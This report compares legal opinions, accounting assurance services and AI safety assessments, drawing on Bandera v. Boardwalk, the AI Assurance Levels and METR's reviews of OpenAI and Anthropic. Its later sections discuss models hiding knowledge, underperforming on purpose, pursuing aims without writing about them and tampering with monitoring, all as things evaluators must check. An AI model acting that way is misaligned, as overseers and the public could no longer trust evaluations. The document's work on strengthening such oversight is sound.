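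| Matching addresses that the lawyer noticed and ignored | The lawyer probably may not rely on it, having good reason to think it unreliable. | The lawyer may not rely on it. |

The actual-knowledge test is predictable and takes little effort to apply, but it gives lawyers a reason not to read too closely. The Treasury's test removes that reason, but lawyers may be judged unfairly in hindsight. Two matching addresses in an 800-page file can look far more obvious after the fraud comes out than they did at the time.

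The Treasury's test is more practical for someone reading an AI assessment, who will seldom find out what the evaluator knew. A good report lists the documents and access the evaluator had, so the reader can ask what a competent evaluator should have noticed with that material.

### The opinion that let Loews buy out Boardwalk's investors

A long Delaware lawsuit, *Bandera v. Boardwalk*, depended on a legal opinion whose main assumptions were partly visible. In 2005, Loews Corporation put its natural gas pipelines into a partnership called Boardwalk and sold part of it to the public. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which sets the maximum rates such pipelines may charge, had just begun to let partnerships count a generous tax allowance among their costs. The partnership agreement included a call right in case FERC reversed this policy. It allowed Boardwalk's general partner,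 a company Loews controlled, to buy out the public investors.

The general partner could use the call right only after it received a written opinion from lawyers that Boardwalk's tax status was reasonably likely to have a "material adverse effect" on its maximum rates, as Traynor (2025) wrote for the majority of the Delaware Supreme Court in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*. The opinion was meant to protect the investors, but they had no say in who wrote it or what it assumed.

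In March 2018, FERC proposed to abolish the allowance. In *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, the trial judge, Laster (2024), identified four things that had to happen before this could materially reduce Boardwalk's rates. FERC had to adopt the policy unchanged and decide a related question about deferred taxes against the pipelines. Somebody had to bring a rate case, the legal proceeding in which FERC changes a pipeline's rates, and Boardwalk had to lose it badly. None of these had happened, and Boardwalk's head of rates thought its pipelines faced minimal risk. Boardwalk's managers drafted a press release saying so. Loews, which wanted to keep the call right available, changed the release to discuss revenues instead of rates.

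By then, Loews had already approached Michael Rosenwasser, a partner at the law firm Baker Botts who had drafted the call right in 2005, about giving the opinion. A colleague who specialised in FERC matters wrote that the proposals were not final and would not affect Boardwalk's rates. Rosenwasser made a simpler argument. He reasoned that FERC bases rates on costs, including the tax allowance, so removing the allowance would lower both costs and rates. This left out the rate case and the unsettled question of deferred taxes. It also changed one cost while holding the others fixed, which FERC may not do when it sets rates.

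Baker Botts supported the argument with figures that Boardwalk prepared. They showed how far each pipeline's costs would fall without the allowance, but not whether its rates would fall too. Laster said this amounted to assuming a 100% likelihood that every pipeline would face a rate case at once and lose. But if each of the four necessary events had an even chance, given that the earlier ones had occurred, the chance of all four would be one in 16. Rosenwasser had decided to read "reasonably likely" as "more likely than not". To meet that standard, the four events would have needed an average chance of about 84% each.

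The final opinion stated some of its assumptions, including that every customer would pay the maximum rate and that FERC would not amend its policy. Baker Botts knew that most of Boardwalk's customers paid discounted or negotiated rates. The opinion did not mention deferred taxes, although Boardwalk had publicly told FERC that it "cannot correctly assess" the effect on its costs until FERC decided how to treat them. Rosenwasser had underlined that passage and put two stars beside it. Laster compared this to a financial adviser calling a deal fair based on forecasts that management had just publicly described as unreliable.

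Loews hired a second law firm, Skadden, to advise whether the general partner could accept the Baker Botts opinion. When Skadden's lawyers objected to some wording in a draft, Loews's general counsel threatened to fire them, and later told colleagues that the firm "fell into line". Skadden advised that it would be reasonable to accept the opinion, but did not itself analyze whether Boardwalk's rates would suffer.

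On 18 July 2018, the general partner bought out the investors for $12.06 a unit, about $1.5 billion in total. Hours later, FERC announced that pipelines could eliminate their deferred-tax balances and that partnerships could still argue for a tax allowance in rate cases. The changes would therefore have no ascertainable effect on Boardwalk's maximum rates.

### What the Delaware courts decided

The investors sued, and in 2021 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, awarded them about $690 million plus interest. It found that Baker Botts had not given its opinion in good faith. *The Latest Bandera Decision*, a summary for lawyers who work on opinions, lists the faults the court identified. They included counterfactual assumptions and assumptions that amounted to the legal conclusions, which the *Statement* also warns against.

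The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 2022 without deciding whether the opinion was honest. The partnership agreement shielded the general partner from damages if it reasonably relied on professional advice, and the court held that the general partner had reasonably relied on Skadden's. The case went back to Laster, who concluded in 2024 that this ruling also defeated the investors' remaining claims, and dismissed them.

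In December 2025, the Supreme Court held three to two that Laster had read too much into the 2022 ruling. Baker Botts had to form its own good-faith judgement by applying independent expertise to the facts. It had not, so the general partner had breached the agreement by using the call right. Skadden's advice did not repair the breach, because Skadden had addressed only whether the first opinion was acceptable. Traynor wrote that letting a second opinion excuse bad faith in the first would be "an unacceptable end run" around an earlier Delaware case that required good faith.

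Traynor also drew on section 95 of the *Restatement (Third) of the Law Governing Lawyers*, an influential summary of American law. The section covers evaluations that lawyers prepare for someone other than their client, and a comment on it describes the lawyer's duty as providing "a fair and objective opinion". Baker Botts had written for its client's side, but the majority saw no reason to apply a lower standard when an opinion affects the finances of outsiders who have no role in producing it.

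The two dissenting justices agreed that the record was "far from perfect" for Loews's side, but they thought the trial judge had substituted his own reading of the call right for the lawyers' and then treated the difference as evidence of bad faith. Five justices had the same notes and emails and still split on whether the lawyers had been honest, so an outsider with only the finished opinion could hardly have been sure.

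In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court's order in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2026) revised one part of the December ruling by reviving a claim that Loews's side had unjustly enriched itself by using the call right. That claim returned to the Court of Chancery, along with one that Loews had wrongfully interfered with the partnership agreement. The general partner remains immune from damages, so any money must come from other defendants. The Court of Chancery heard argument on both claims in July 2026 and had not ruled by early August. Suits such as *Fortress v. Dechert* raise the separate question of whether a law firm must pay for a bad opinion.

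The Baker Botts opinion was not an ordinary closing opinion, and lawyers have only recently begun to work out how far closing-opinion practice applies to other kinds. In Our Opinion (2024), a newsletter for opinion lawyers, introduced an article by Art Field as the first to address that question directly. One difference is that Boardwalk's investors, unlike a bank, could not respond to an assumption they disliked by demanding a change or refusing to sell, so stating the assumption protected them much less. Most readers of an AI safety assessment are in the same position, since they receive a finished report on a model that the developer is already selling.

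Much of the evidence of bad faith came from private notes and emails, which the investors would not have seen without a lawsuit. But Boardwalk's comments to FERC were public, and they contradicted the basis of the opinion. Comparing an assurance with what the developer tells regulators, investors and customers takes little effort and may reveal a similar conflict.

### Four tests for an AI assessment

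The lawyers' rules translate into four tests for AI assessments. The knowledge test below borrows the Treasury's stricter standard, and the examples are invented.

| Test | Question | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Did the assessor know, or should it have known, that the representation was false or unreliable? | A developer states that its misuse filter ran throughout June. The logs it sent have a nine-day gap, but the evaluator read only the summary. |
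| Conclusion | Does the representation amount to the conclusion itself? | A developer states that its model "has no dangerous capabilities", and the evaluator reports the same on that basis. |
| Unstated assumption | Does the conclusion depend on something that the assessor left out and knew to be wrong? | An evaluator tests a model without internet access and calls it safe to release, knowing that the released version will have access. |
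| Misleading | Does the assessor recognise that the report will mislead its readers, even if each sentence is true? | An evaluator finds a model safe "assuming that nobody modifies it", knowing that anyone can download and modify it. |

An evaluator cannot rely on the developer's statement about dangerous capabilities, because it contains all the judgements the evaluator is there to make: which abilities count as dangerous, how much ability is too much, and whether the tests were good enough to reveal it. An evaluator who accepts the statement is only repeating the developer's opinion.

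The developer could instead supply facts. It might write that on 4 May its staff gave the model 200 questions about handling dangerous viruses, with web search switched on, and that the model answered 31 correctly while a group of trained biologists averaged 120. The evaluator still has only the developer's word for those numbers, but it can now ask whether the questions were hard enough, whether staff tried different instructions, and whether a model that scores 31 could help an attacker. The developer could be lying about the score, but the claim is specific enough that anyone with the test records could expose the lie.

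An evaluator with no biologists on its staff may need someone else to explain what a score of 31 means. The Joint Committee on Statement of Opinion Practices allows lawyers to rely on a certificate from an appropriate source, or on a stated assumption, for matters outside their expertise. An outside biologist would be a good source by that standard. The developer's biologist may know just as much, but an evaluator who relies on that person should state in its report that the developer employs them.

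Some developer statements come close to asserting the conclusion the assessor is supposed to reach. OpenAI told METR that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is nearly the same as saying that METR was right. This was acceptable as a check on measurements METR had made itself, but if METR had measured nothing, it would have been taking its conclusion from OpenAI.

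The missing logs in the first example show why AI assessors should be cautious about adopting the lawyers' presumption about missing minutes. Board meetings follow a set form and most are routine, so a lawyer has some idea of what a lost page contained. A nine-day gap in a filter's logs may mean either the logging or the filter failed. An evaluator cannot tell which without asking the developer, whose answer would be another claim to check.

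Assessors of AI systems should also leave fewer assumptions unstated than lawyers do. Experienced readers of closing opinions know that the lawyers have assumed the signatures are genuine, but readers of AI assessments have no shared understanding about which version of a system the assessor tested, what tools the system had or whether its safeguards were on. Developers change these things often, so an assessor should state its assumptions about them even when it has no reason to think them wrong.

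Stating the assumption is not always enough. In the example of the downloadable model, the evaluator disclosed that its finding applies only to an unmodified model, much as Baker Botts disclosed that it assumed maximum rates for every customer. But a hospital or a regulator wants to know about the model people will use, which may have been modified. The evaluator could fix the report by saying in its conclusion that the safeguards work on the original model, but that a user who modifies it may be able to remove them.

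### Whether legal rules suit uncertain claims

One might object that these rules suit only questions with definite answers, such as whether a board voted. Many questions about AI, such as whether a model will behave well next year, have no such answer yet. A rule against relying on statements "known to be false" has little effect if nobody knows what is true.

Legal practice gives this objection some support. The *Statement* confines opinions to "reasonably specific and determinable matters of law", and lawyers should not be expected to give opinions on economic forecasts or valuations. So lawyers handle some uncertainty by declining to answer. An AI evaluator that did the same would have little to say about many of the risks people most want assessed.

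But the opinion in *Bandera* was a prediction about what a regulator would do, and the courts could still assess it. They asked whether the lawyers had honestly applied their expertise to what they knew, which did not require working out the correct probability that Boardwalk's rates would fall. Traynor upheld a finding that there were "too many known unknowns" for Baker Botts to give the opinion in good faith before FERC provided further guidance, which it was likely to do within weeks. Circular 230 likewise requires forecasts and assumptions about future events to be reasonable.

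The same approach works for AI because uncertain conclusions usually rest on some definite facts. For example, the number of questions a model answered on 4 May is a definite fact, even if it is uncertain whether the model would help an attacker. The tests for knowledge and unstated assumptions can apply to such facts, while the other two tests keep the developer from supplying the final judgement and the assessor from overstating it. If an important fact will be available soon, the evaluator can wait for it, or limit its conclusion to what the evidence supports if the developer will release the model first.

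The objection is stronger against the phrase "should have known". A court can judge what a reasonable tax adviser would have noticed because many people have given tax advice for a long time. AI evaluation is much newer, and two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a strange test score should have made them doubt the developer's account. Evaluators could narrow that disagreement by writing down, before they see any results, which findings would make them stop relying on each key representation. A reader could then compare the results with that list instead of guessing what a reasonable evaluator would have done.

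## Levels of verification in auditing, certification and AI assessment

An assessor can follow every rule about reliance and still check very little, so a reader also needs to know the level of assurance. Accountants have a well-established scale for this, with four services that differ in how much is checked and in the wording used.

### Four services for one set of accounts

Suppose a furniture company wants a bank loan, and its accounts show $2 million of unsold stock in a warehouse. How much the bank learns about the stock depends on which service the company buys.

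In a compilation, the accountant turns management's figures into properly presented accounts. IFAC's *International Standard on Related Services 4410*, the international standard for this work, does not require the accountant to verify that the information is accurate or complete. The accountant can put the $2 million on the right line without visiting the warehouse. In the model American report in O'Reilly's *Sample Compilation Reports*, the accountants write that they "do not express an opinion, a conclusion, nor provide any form of assurance". The bank benefits from the accountants' skill in presenting accounts, but it has only management's word for the figures.

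For agreed-upon procedures, the accountant carries out a list of steps agreed with the client and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. One finding might be that the accountant counted 412 sofas on 30 June, while management's list showed 430. The bank must decide whether the 18 missing sofas matter. Regulators, funding bodies and creditors ask for these reports to support loan or grant applications, according to the IAASB, the board that writes the international standards. The current standard for these procedures, *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)*, covers work agreed since the start of 2022.

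CPA Ireland (2015) lists both compilations and agreed-upon procedures as giving "no assurance", which means that the accountant offers no conclusion. A newcomer may wrongly take the term as a measure of how much the accountant checked. In the example, the accountant checked nothing for the compilation but counted every sofa for the agreed-upon procedures.

In a review, the accountant mostly analyses the figures and asks management about them, as the Journal of Accountancy explains. If stock has doubled while sales have fallen, the accountant will ask why, and a plausible answer may settle the matter. The accountant then reports not being aware of any material change that the accounts need, which is often called negative assurance, according to The Sun's newspaper column *The accountant's perspective*. An American review report must also state that a review is "substantially less in scope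 than an audit", according to Caseware's *Review report required elements matrix*. A review can expose inconsistent figures, but a manager who invents a consistent set has a good chance of passing.

An auditor gathers evidence beyond management's answers, for example by watching the stock count, opening some of the boxes, tracing purchases to invoices and writing to suppliers for confirmation. The auditor then gives a positive conclusion that the accounts present the company's position fairly in all material respects. This provides reasonable assurance, which *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, the rules for audits of American public companies, defines as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". Auditors must look for material errors and material fraud, and they may not assume that management is either honest or dishonest. They test only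 samples, so management's word matters most for whatever the samples missed and for anything that nobody recorded.

The bank can tell from the name of the service what the accountant should have done, but inspectors sometimes find that the accountant did less. The SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* reports that some auditors have responded to a risk of fraud only by making inquiries. Their work on the items most likely to be false was therefore closer to a review than an audit.

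### Why a signed statement cannot stand alone

Auditors still need written assurances from management. Near the end of an audit, the company's leaders sign a letter stating, among other things, that they have recorded every transaction and given the auditor all the relevant information. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018), Ireland's version of the international rule, requires these written representations but does not treat them as sufficient evidence on their own for any matter they cover. Even a reliable letter does not reduce the other evidence the auditor must gather. The American rule, AS 2805, likewise describes management's statements as "not a substitute" for audit procedures.

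Management's signed letter is necessary because other evidence cannot settle some questions. In IAASA's example, an auditor must ask management before concluding that it has handed over everything relevant, because the documents received do not show whether others were withheld. A written request may also make managers think harder about their answer, and a refusal to sign is a warning.

Intentions raise a similar problem. The value of an investment may depend on whether management plans to keep it, and only management knows that. The auditor needs the plan in writing, but can also consider whether the company has carried out its past plans, why it chose this one, whether it can follow it, and whether anything else in the audit contradicts it. An evaluator could usefully ask the same questions when a conclusion depends on a developer's promise to keep its safeguards switched on.

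Under the Irish rule, an auditor must decline to give an opinion, known as a disclaimer, if management refuses to sign the core statements or if doubts about management's integrity make those statements unreliable. Under the PCAOB rule, a refusal to sign rules out a clean opinion and ordinarily justifies a disclaimer or resignation.

AS 2805 also requires an auditor to qualify or disclaim the opinion if the auditor is prevented from carrying out a necessary procedure on a material matter, even if management has signed a statement about that matter. Under this rule, a developer that offered a signed account of its training instead of the training logs would not get a clean opinion if the auditor considered the logs necessary.

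METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how far AI evaluation is from this standard. An auditor with only OpenAI's assertions about training and some weak evidence of its own would have had to gather more evidence or issue a qualified opinion. METR broke no rule, since it was not conducting an audit, but its conclusion does not deserve the weight of an audit opinion.

Evaluators could adopt the auditors' rules about signatures and dates now. Under AS 2805, the people who sign the letter should be responsible for the matters in it and know about them. They are normally the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The letter carries the date of the auditor's report, so that it covers events up to that day. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI could have confirmed, in a statement signed on the day METR published, whether it released the version METR tested.

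### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a service company's own description of its system and on the company's controls. Controls are the procedures and settings that protect the company's systems and its customers' data. The criteria always include security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

Opinions on a company's own description also occur elsewhere. For example, the accountants who examined Thomson Reuters's guide to compilations and reviews also gave an opinion on the company's description of it.

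This arrangement protects readers more than a description that nobody has examined. If a vendor writes that it encrypts its backups, the accountant has to check whether it does. But the vendor still decides what counts as part of the system. The accountant should object if an omission makes the description misleading, but can do so only if they know about the omission.

SOC 2 reports come in two types. Suppose a vendor's rule is to cancel departing employees' passwords within one day. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the accountant checks that the vendor's description of its system is fair and that the rule was in place and suitably designed on that date. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the accountant also tests whether the rule worked throughout the period, perhaps by checking when 25 of the people who left lost access. The Type 2 report lists the tests and any failures.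 If the vendor forgot to cancel passwords in March, the Type 2 tests might reveal it, while a Type 1 report could be entirely favourable.

Neither type of report covers systems outside the description, or what happens after the report's date or period. The vendor may also exclude its suppliers' controls, which matters if it rents its AI model from another company. The accountant measures the controls against the vendor's own commitments. If the vendor promises to delete data within 90 days, the accountant can check that it does so, but doesn't judge whether 90 days is too long for a customer.

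A SOC 2 report is also no evidence that an AI model behaves well. A vendor with sound password controls could still sell a chatbot that gives made-up drug doses. The quarterly technical tests in AIUC-1 address some of this gap, which is a good reason to use the two together. Vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified", but the accountant's opinion may be unfavourable, so a customer needs to read the report.

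### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. A level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, so an auditor could in principle find, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Scope and duration | Access | Assumptions left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
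| AAL-1, limited assurance | One AI system, typically over a few weeks | Several versions of the model, its written reasoning, the option to turn off safety filters, some internal documents, and written statements about training | The company's statements are largely true, and it is hiding nothing. |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, over months | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing power, and staff from several departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. |
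| AAL-3, high assurance | All the company's activities, over several years | Full access to models and training data, detailed logs, internal messages about safety, and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works as intended, and at least one auditor is honest and competent. |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | The whole company and its hardware, continuously | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, short-notice visits, and several independent audit teams | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied encryption. |

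The paper treats AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which predates the scale by two months, fits this level fairly well. The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that the auditors "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Accountants use the same negative form in a review. The paper concedes that work at this level would not count as an audit in some other fields.

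At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, and compare the written rules with what staff did. These checks can reveal carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but probably not a secret training run or a long-planned deception. A financial audit also relies on samples, but it is more demanding in this respect because the auditor must seek reasonable assurance against fraud as well as error.

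An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs. A skilled enough company could still tamper with the monitoring, and the paper acknowledges that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. Only AAL-4 is meant to hold up against a well-resourced developer that cheats whenever it can. Its design borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, and the paper suggests that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with AI safety standards.

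Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026, given enough investment in standard methods and in protecting company secrets. They judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. With great uncertainty, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. The fuller access that METR had for its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a step towards AAL-2, but that level requires more than access.

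Some people outside the project have begun to use the scale informally. RockCyber, a consultancy, suggests that companies buying AI use it to grade vendors' evidence by independence and depth of access instead of page count. That is sensible, but a vendor's document does not qualify for a level just because it is detailed, since the vendor may have written it without any outside assessor.

The scale is also still too vague to settle many disputes about what level an assessment reached. In *The Launch of AVERI*, which announced the nonprofit research institute he cofounded, Brundage described the paper as "only a vision" that needs much more detail before it can serve as an auditing standard. AEF-1 is the first standard from a group of AI evaluators that includes AVERI, and he called it an early "bronze standard". It is unclear, for instance, when a company should have to give auditors information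 about training. The AI Underwriting Company, the firm behind AIUC-1, is one of AVERI's donors and has a commercial interest in demand for assurance, though no donor provides most of AVERI's money.

A harder problem is that each level combines several features that need not go together. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a news summary, describes the levels mostly by how long an audit takes and how much the auditor can see, which are the easiest features to report. But an auditor could spend six months inside a company without checking the one statement on which the conclusion depends. A single grade for the whole audit would hide that omission, so it would help if auditors gave a level for each main conclusion.

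### The scales side by side

The table below starts with the work that depends most on the developer's word. In accounting, "developer" means the company's management.

| What the assessor still takes on the developer's word | Accounts | Service company's controls | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Compilation | The company's own description, before anyone examines it | The developer's own safety report |
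| Everything outside an agreed list of steps | Agreed-upon procedures | No equivalent | An outside evaluator's test score, published without a conclusion |
| Most statements that seem plausible and consistent | Review | No equivalent | AAL-1 |
| Whether the controls worked on other days | No equivalent | SOC 2 Type 1 | No equivalent |
| Much of what lies outside the samples | Audit | SOC 2 Type 2 | AAL-2 |
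| Little, provided that the monitoring works | No equivalent | No equivalent | AAL-3 |
| Almost nothing | No equivalent | No equivalent | AAL-4 |

The matches are rough. An AAL-1 evaluator tests the model directly, which is more than an accountant does in a review, but relies mainly on the developer for information about the model's training and the developer's other systems. Agreed-upon procedures could be placed higher or lower in the table, because the agreed steps might be trivial or very thorough.

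To see where an assessment fits in the table, suppose a developer wants to show that its new model cannot help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Over six weeks, an evaluator turns off the safety filters, asks the model 300 questions of its own, and repeats three of the developer's 12 tests, getting nearly the same scores. The developer signs a letter stating that training did not teach the model to hide its knowledge and that the tested version is the one customers will get. The evaluator sees no training logs. It reports finding no evidence that the model could give such help.

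This is an AAL-1 assessment, although repeating the developer's tests is a method from AAL-2. Both statements in the letter are key representations, and the evaluator has only the developer's word for them. If training did teach the model to hide its knowledge, the scores are too low, and repeating the tests will produce the same misleading scores. If customers get a different version, the scores may be correct but describe the wrong model. More questions would not raise the assessment above AAL-1, because a conclusion can be no stronger than the evidence for its least supported key representation.

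A financial auditor would reach a similar view. The 300 answers are like the findings from agreed-upon procedures, since they record the results of a particular test. The conclusion has the form of a review. The letter could not support an audit opinion, because nothing else backs it up. To approach AAL-2, the evaluator would need to sample the training logs, check that the tested model is the one on sale, and spend months studying how the company works.

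### Choosing a level

The right level of verification depends first on what would happen if the conclusion were wrong. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirming selected parts of the developer's work may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while a model close to one may also need independent tests. Accountants have a similar rule of thumb. IFAC's *Choosing the Right Service* (2020) compares the four accounting services and, according to The Sun's summary, advises that a review can suit a company that the law exempts from an audit but whose bank or shareholders want some assurance.

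Higher levels cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and either of the two levels above that several million dollars a year. Suppose moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 costs an extra $500,000, and a missed fault would cause $100 million of harm. The extra checking is worth its price if it lowers the chance of missing the fault by at least half a percentage point. If the fault would cause $1 million of harm, the checking would have to lower that chance by at least 50 percentage points, which is rarely plausible.

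Because the developer usually pays for the audit while other people bear much of the harm, it has a reason to choose a lower level of verification than the public would want. An auditor chosen by the developer may also be lenient in the hope of getting more work. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

Confidentiality can rule out a level of verification even when everyone is willing to pay for it. An AAL-3 auditor needs full access to the model and its training data, which a developer may regard as its most valuable secrets and which a thief could misuse. Auditors could work on the company's premises, on devices that it monitors, or through secure hardware that hides the model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the developer. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried the secure hardware approach with Anthropic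 and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until such methods work for large models, an auditor who cannot get full access should claim a lower level.

Readers may mistake a lower level of assurance for a higher one because the names can mislead. Under the American auditing rules, an ordinary financial audit gives "a high level of assurance", but on the AI scale "high assurance" means AAL-3, which requires years of monitoring and far more access than a financial auditor normally has. At AAL-1, "limited assurance" means that the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, though the term can sound only slightly weaker than full assurance.

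Assurance levels also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that AAL-1 conclusions have "a short half-life" and propose that any certificate lapse or drop to a lower level when the system changes materially. A six-month-old AAL-1 report gives a customer very little assurance about the current version of a model that the developer updates every month.

To prevent misreading, accountants state the limits of their work in the report itself, for example that a review is substantially less in scope than an audit. Under PCAOB standards, an auditor who could not examine something must refer to the adjustments that the missing evidence might have shown to be necessary, so that readers think about what could be wrong with the accounts. The auditor may not write that the accounts are fair "except for the above-mentioned limitation".

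The evaluator in the virus example could follow the same practice and put the following beside its conclusion:

> This is a limited assessment of one version of the model, completed on 4 May. We found no evidence that this version could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. We did not see the training logs. If training taught the model to hide its knowledge, its real ability could be much greater than our tests showed. We have only the developer's word that it did not, and that customers will get the version we tested.

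## Testing the developer's description

The evaluator in the virus example had only the developer's word that training had not taught the model to hide its knowledge. An assessor in that position can do a lot to test such a claim without spending months inside the company. The table below lists six checks on a similar key claim, that the developer never scored the model's written reasoning during training. If that claim is false, the written reasoning is poor evidence of what the model intends. The checks start with the one that depends most on the developer.

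| Check | What the assessor does | Falsehood it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific written question | Asks whether any training score depended on the written reasoning | A vague claim that the developer will not repeat in precise terms | A lie or an honest mistake |
| Follow-up | Asks how the developer knows, and for the analysis behind the answer | An answer that nobody had looked into | A faulty or invented analysis |
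| Separate interviews | Asks engineers who have not seen the written answer | An official answer that staff know to be wrong | A mistake that the staff share |
| Original records | Reads a random sample of what the scoring program received | A sincere belief that the records contradict | Faults in records that the developer did not hand over |
| Outside confirmation | Asks the company that rents out the computers how much training took place | Missing or invented records | Anything the outsider cannot see |
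| Direct test | Changes the written reasoning, leaves the rest alone and sees whether the score moves | A false belief about how the system works, even if everyone holds it | A difference between the system under test and the one the developer used |

### Questions and follow-ups

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report relied mostly on questions and follow-ups. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. According to an appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared a draft with a small METR team on 20 August 2025, and METR sent back an assurance checklist like the one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption METR wanted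 to make and briefly explain why.

In its checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm specific facts about the model's training. One was that training had never directly penalised the model for reasoning about scheming, deception or cheating. If METR had only asked whether the model's written reasoning was trustworthy, Anthropic could have answered "yes" in good conscience without looking anything up. Another item was that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any stage of training, and that Anthropic had been running monitoring that should have detected it. The monitoring condition matters because a company that never looked could truthfully report that it had seen nothing.

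Anthropic completed the checklist, though METR could not publish the answers. METR then asked for more detail on five subjects, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had raised a formal complaint about the report.

One of these follow-ups changed an answer. Anthropic had first indicated that it put a negligible amount of training pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the first answer to miscommunication inside the company, and there is no sign that anyone lied. Asking for details was enough to prompt the correction because Anthropic had to check before it could answer.

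The correction affected METR's view of the evidence. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly over whether Opus 4 might be pursuing bad aims without writing about them, which was more plausible if training had discouraged such writing. METR still considered this unlikely and agreed that the overall risk was very low, because the model's abilities were limited and earlier models had given little cause for concern. The review also seems to have changed Anthropic's practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says that its drafting and reviews supported changes to training that were meant to make written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

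A second follow-up produced more detail but no verification. METR asked how Anthropic had estimated the growth in "effective compute" between its models. Effective compute is the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without better algorithms, so a modest increase is a reason not to expect a dramatic jump in ability. Anthropic at first shared a little about its method, then later explained how it had estimated the gains from better algorithms and said whether Opus 4's final score on a programming benchmark fitted a projection from early in training. METR could criticise the method but could not directly verify the estimates, and readers could not verify them either because Anthropic redacted them. Apart from some details about Opus 4.1, these were the only redactions that METR considered material to its assessment.

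### Interviews with staff

After reading the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. An engineer who knows the official answer may repeat it out of loyalty or assume that whoever wrote it knew better. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one interviews.

METR had managed to interview one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistency between what that employee believed and what Anthropic had written.

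One interview is weak evidence. Suppose that one in five of the relevant employees knew something that contradicted the checklist, and that all of them would mention it if asked. A single interview with a randomly chosen employee would miss the problem 80% of the time, while ten interviews would miss it about 11% of the time. Volunteers are also not a random sample, because an employee with doubts might be the first to answer an open call or might avoid one that colleagues can see. METR's freedom to approach other people was therefore valuable, even though it had little time to use it.

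METR had also asked Anthropic to let employees review the company's checklist answers. The two requests conflict, because an employee who has read the answers is no longer an independent witness. An assessor can avoid this conflict by holding the interviews first and asking the developer to circulate the answers afterwards.

### Tracing a survey result back to the answers

In 2026, METR followed one of Anthropic's claims through two reviews. Anthropic had surveyed 16 of its staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. It reported that none believed it could.

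METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), finished in March, compared the risk report with Anthropic's own system card for the model. The system card disclosed that three people had first answered that a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic counted all five as negative only after contacting them again. METR warned that following up with only these five might have pressed them to change their minds, but it did not yet know what they had said.

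Anthropic later gave METR summaries of the conversations, which showed that one of the five, whose answer had been miscounted, had never directly answered the survey question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the accurate result as 15 negative answers and one blank. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the other four hard, but it had not received the original messages. These would have been better evidence, since whoever writes a summary decides what to leave out.

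Even 15 genuine negatives would have been weak evidence, because the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. Staff also read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. METR thought this might have nudged them towards lower answers.

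METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had lacked outside evidence, such as several months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A reader should therefore not treat the survey and METR's agreement as supporting each other.

METR published two versions of each of its 2026 reviews, one assessing Anthropic's report as first received and one taking corrections into account. In the later version of the May review, METR no longer objects to the miscount and has no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR recommends the earlier version. That is good advice, because the errors in a developer's first answers help readers estimate how many errors remain in the answers that nobody followed up.

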